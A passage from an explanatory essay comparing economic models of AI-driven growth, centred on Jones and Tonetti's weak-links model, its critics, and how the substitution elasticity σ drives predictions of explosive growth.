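Coey (*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, 2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti's model contains little that is specific to AI. In the model, better ideas raise productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, although a scarce task should attract extra research. The model also doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot describe AI improving itself. Coey adds that AI may change how productive research is, so a relationship estimated from past data may no longer hold.

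The history of invention partly supports both sides. The shortage of weavers drew Edmund Cartwright's attention to the power loom almost at once, but good machines took decades to spread.

Bayesian Investor's main objection is that a general-purpose robot could take over many of the remaining tasks together. Past machines did a narrow range of tasks, so people had to solve the problems of each new task separately. The blog expects robots to match typical human workers around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. It also notes that most of Jones and Tonetti's industry data end in 2017, before the latest advances in AI.

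This objection also limits what estimates of σ can show. The estimates come from economies where machines could not do most of the work, so firms could respond to higher wages only by using the machines they had. They may describe those economies well without showing what firms would do if they could buy a machine for any job. Jones and Tonetti's own model makes people and machines perfect substitutes within a task once machines can do it. A low σ between tasks is therefore not evidence of when machines will be able to do the remaining tasks.

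*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, gives a further reason to expect fast growth. If AI can do most human work, an economy can build more workers instead of waiting for the population to grow. Doubling the number of machines and AI workers would roughly double output, and more research would raise it further. But Erdil and Besiroglu did not think high confidence in explosive growth was justified, partly because regulation and physical bottlenecks might slow it.

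### How Jones and Tonetti respond

Jones and Tonetti accept that growth under AI may not follow past patterns. They regard their two simulations as extremes and expect the actual outcome to fall between them. They do not claim that weak links hold back growth forever, because growth in the faster simulation ultimately explodes if machines can eventually take over nearly all tasks.

They expect the last tasks to take a long time to automate. Jones's example is self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after a 2005 race for driverless vehicles. Another example is radiology. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more, partly because the job includes much more than reading scans. Electricity and computers each took about fifty years to change the economy.

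These examples show how long the last part of a job can take to automate. They are weaker evidence about systems that can learn many jobs, because self-driving cars and systems that read scans were each built for one job. But even a robot that could do any job would have to be manufactured in large numbers, and firms would have to reorganise around it, as AT&T did before it could replace its operators.

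Jones also warns against preparing only for slow change. He writes in the abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its harms sooner, because someone can do great damage by attacking a single link, such as the financial system.

### Which disagreements depend on σ

Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for the strength of their feedback loop:

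(people's improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ))/initial growth of output

The automation rate is the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year. With people improving by 0.5% a year and output initially growing by 3%, the formula gives these results:

| Automation rate | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business) | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 4% (computer industry) | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.6 |

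Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.7 therefore strengthens the loop as much as raising the automation rate from 1.7% to 4%. Someone who expects the pace of automation to stay the same could still predict an explosion if they thought σ was higher.

Differences in σ also explain most of the gap between the gains these models predict from unlimited cognitive labour. Lowering σ from 0.67 to 0.3 reduces Davidson's predicted gain from fourfold to about 35%, which is close to Jones and Tonetti's 19%. The rest of the gap comes from the models' different assumptions about the share of income that goes to cognitive work.

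Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones and Tonetti mainly about when full automation will arrive. If machines can do unlimited amounts of 95% of tasks while the supply of the other 5% stays the same, output rises 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3, 20-fold at σ = 0.5 and about 1,100-fold at σ = 0.7. If machines can do every task, human labour doesn't limit output at any of these values. Someone who expects full automation around 2030 therefore has little reason to care about σ between human and machine tasks, although σ still matters for inputs such as energy and land.

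Karger, Kuusela and colleagues found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how quickly AI would progress. These disagreements could come from different assumptions about σ, robots, or how quickly firms would invest.

The income share of computers offers an early test of whether AI is removing many weak links at once. The share rises when machines take over new tasks faster than computing gets cheaper, as probably happened in the late 1990s, and falls when cheaper computing is used mainly for tasks machines already do. If AI is removing many weak links, the share should climb well above its earlier peak of 4.3% and stay there. A brief rise would be weaker evidence, because a chip shortage could also cause one.
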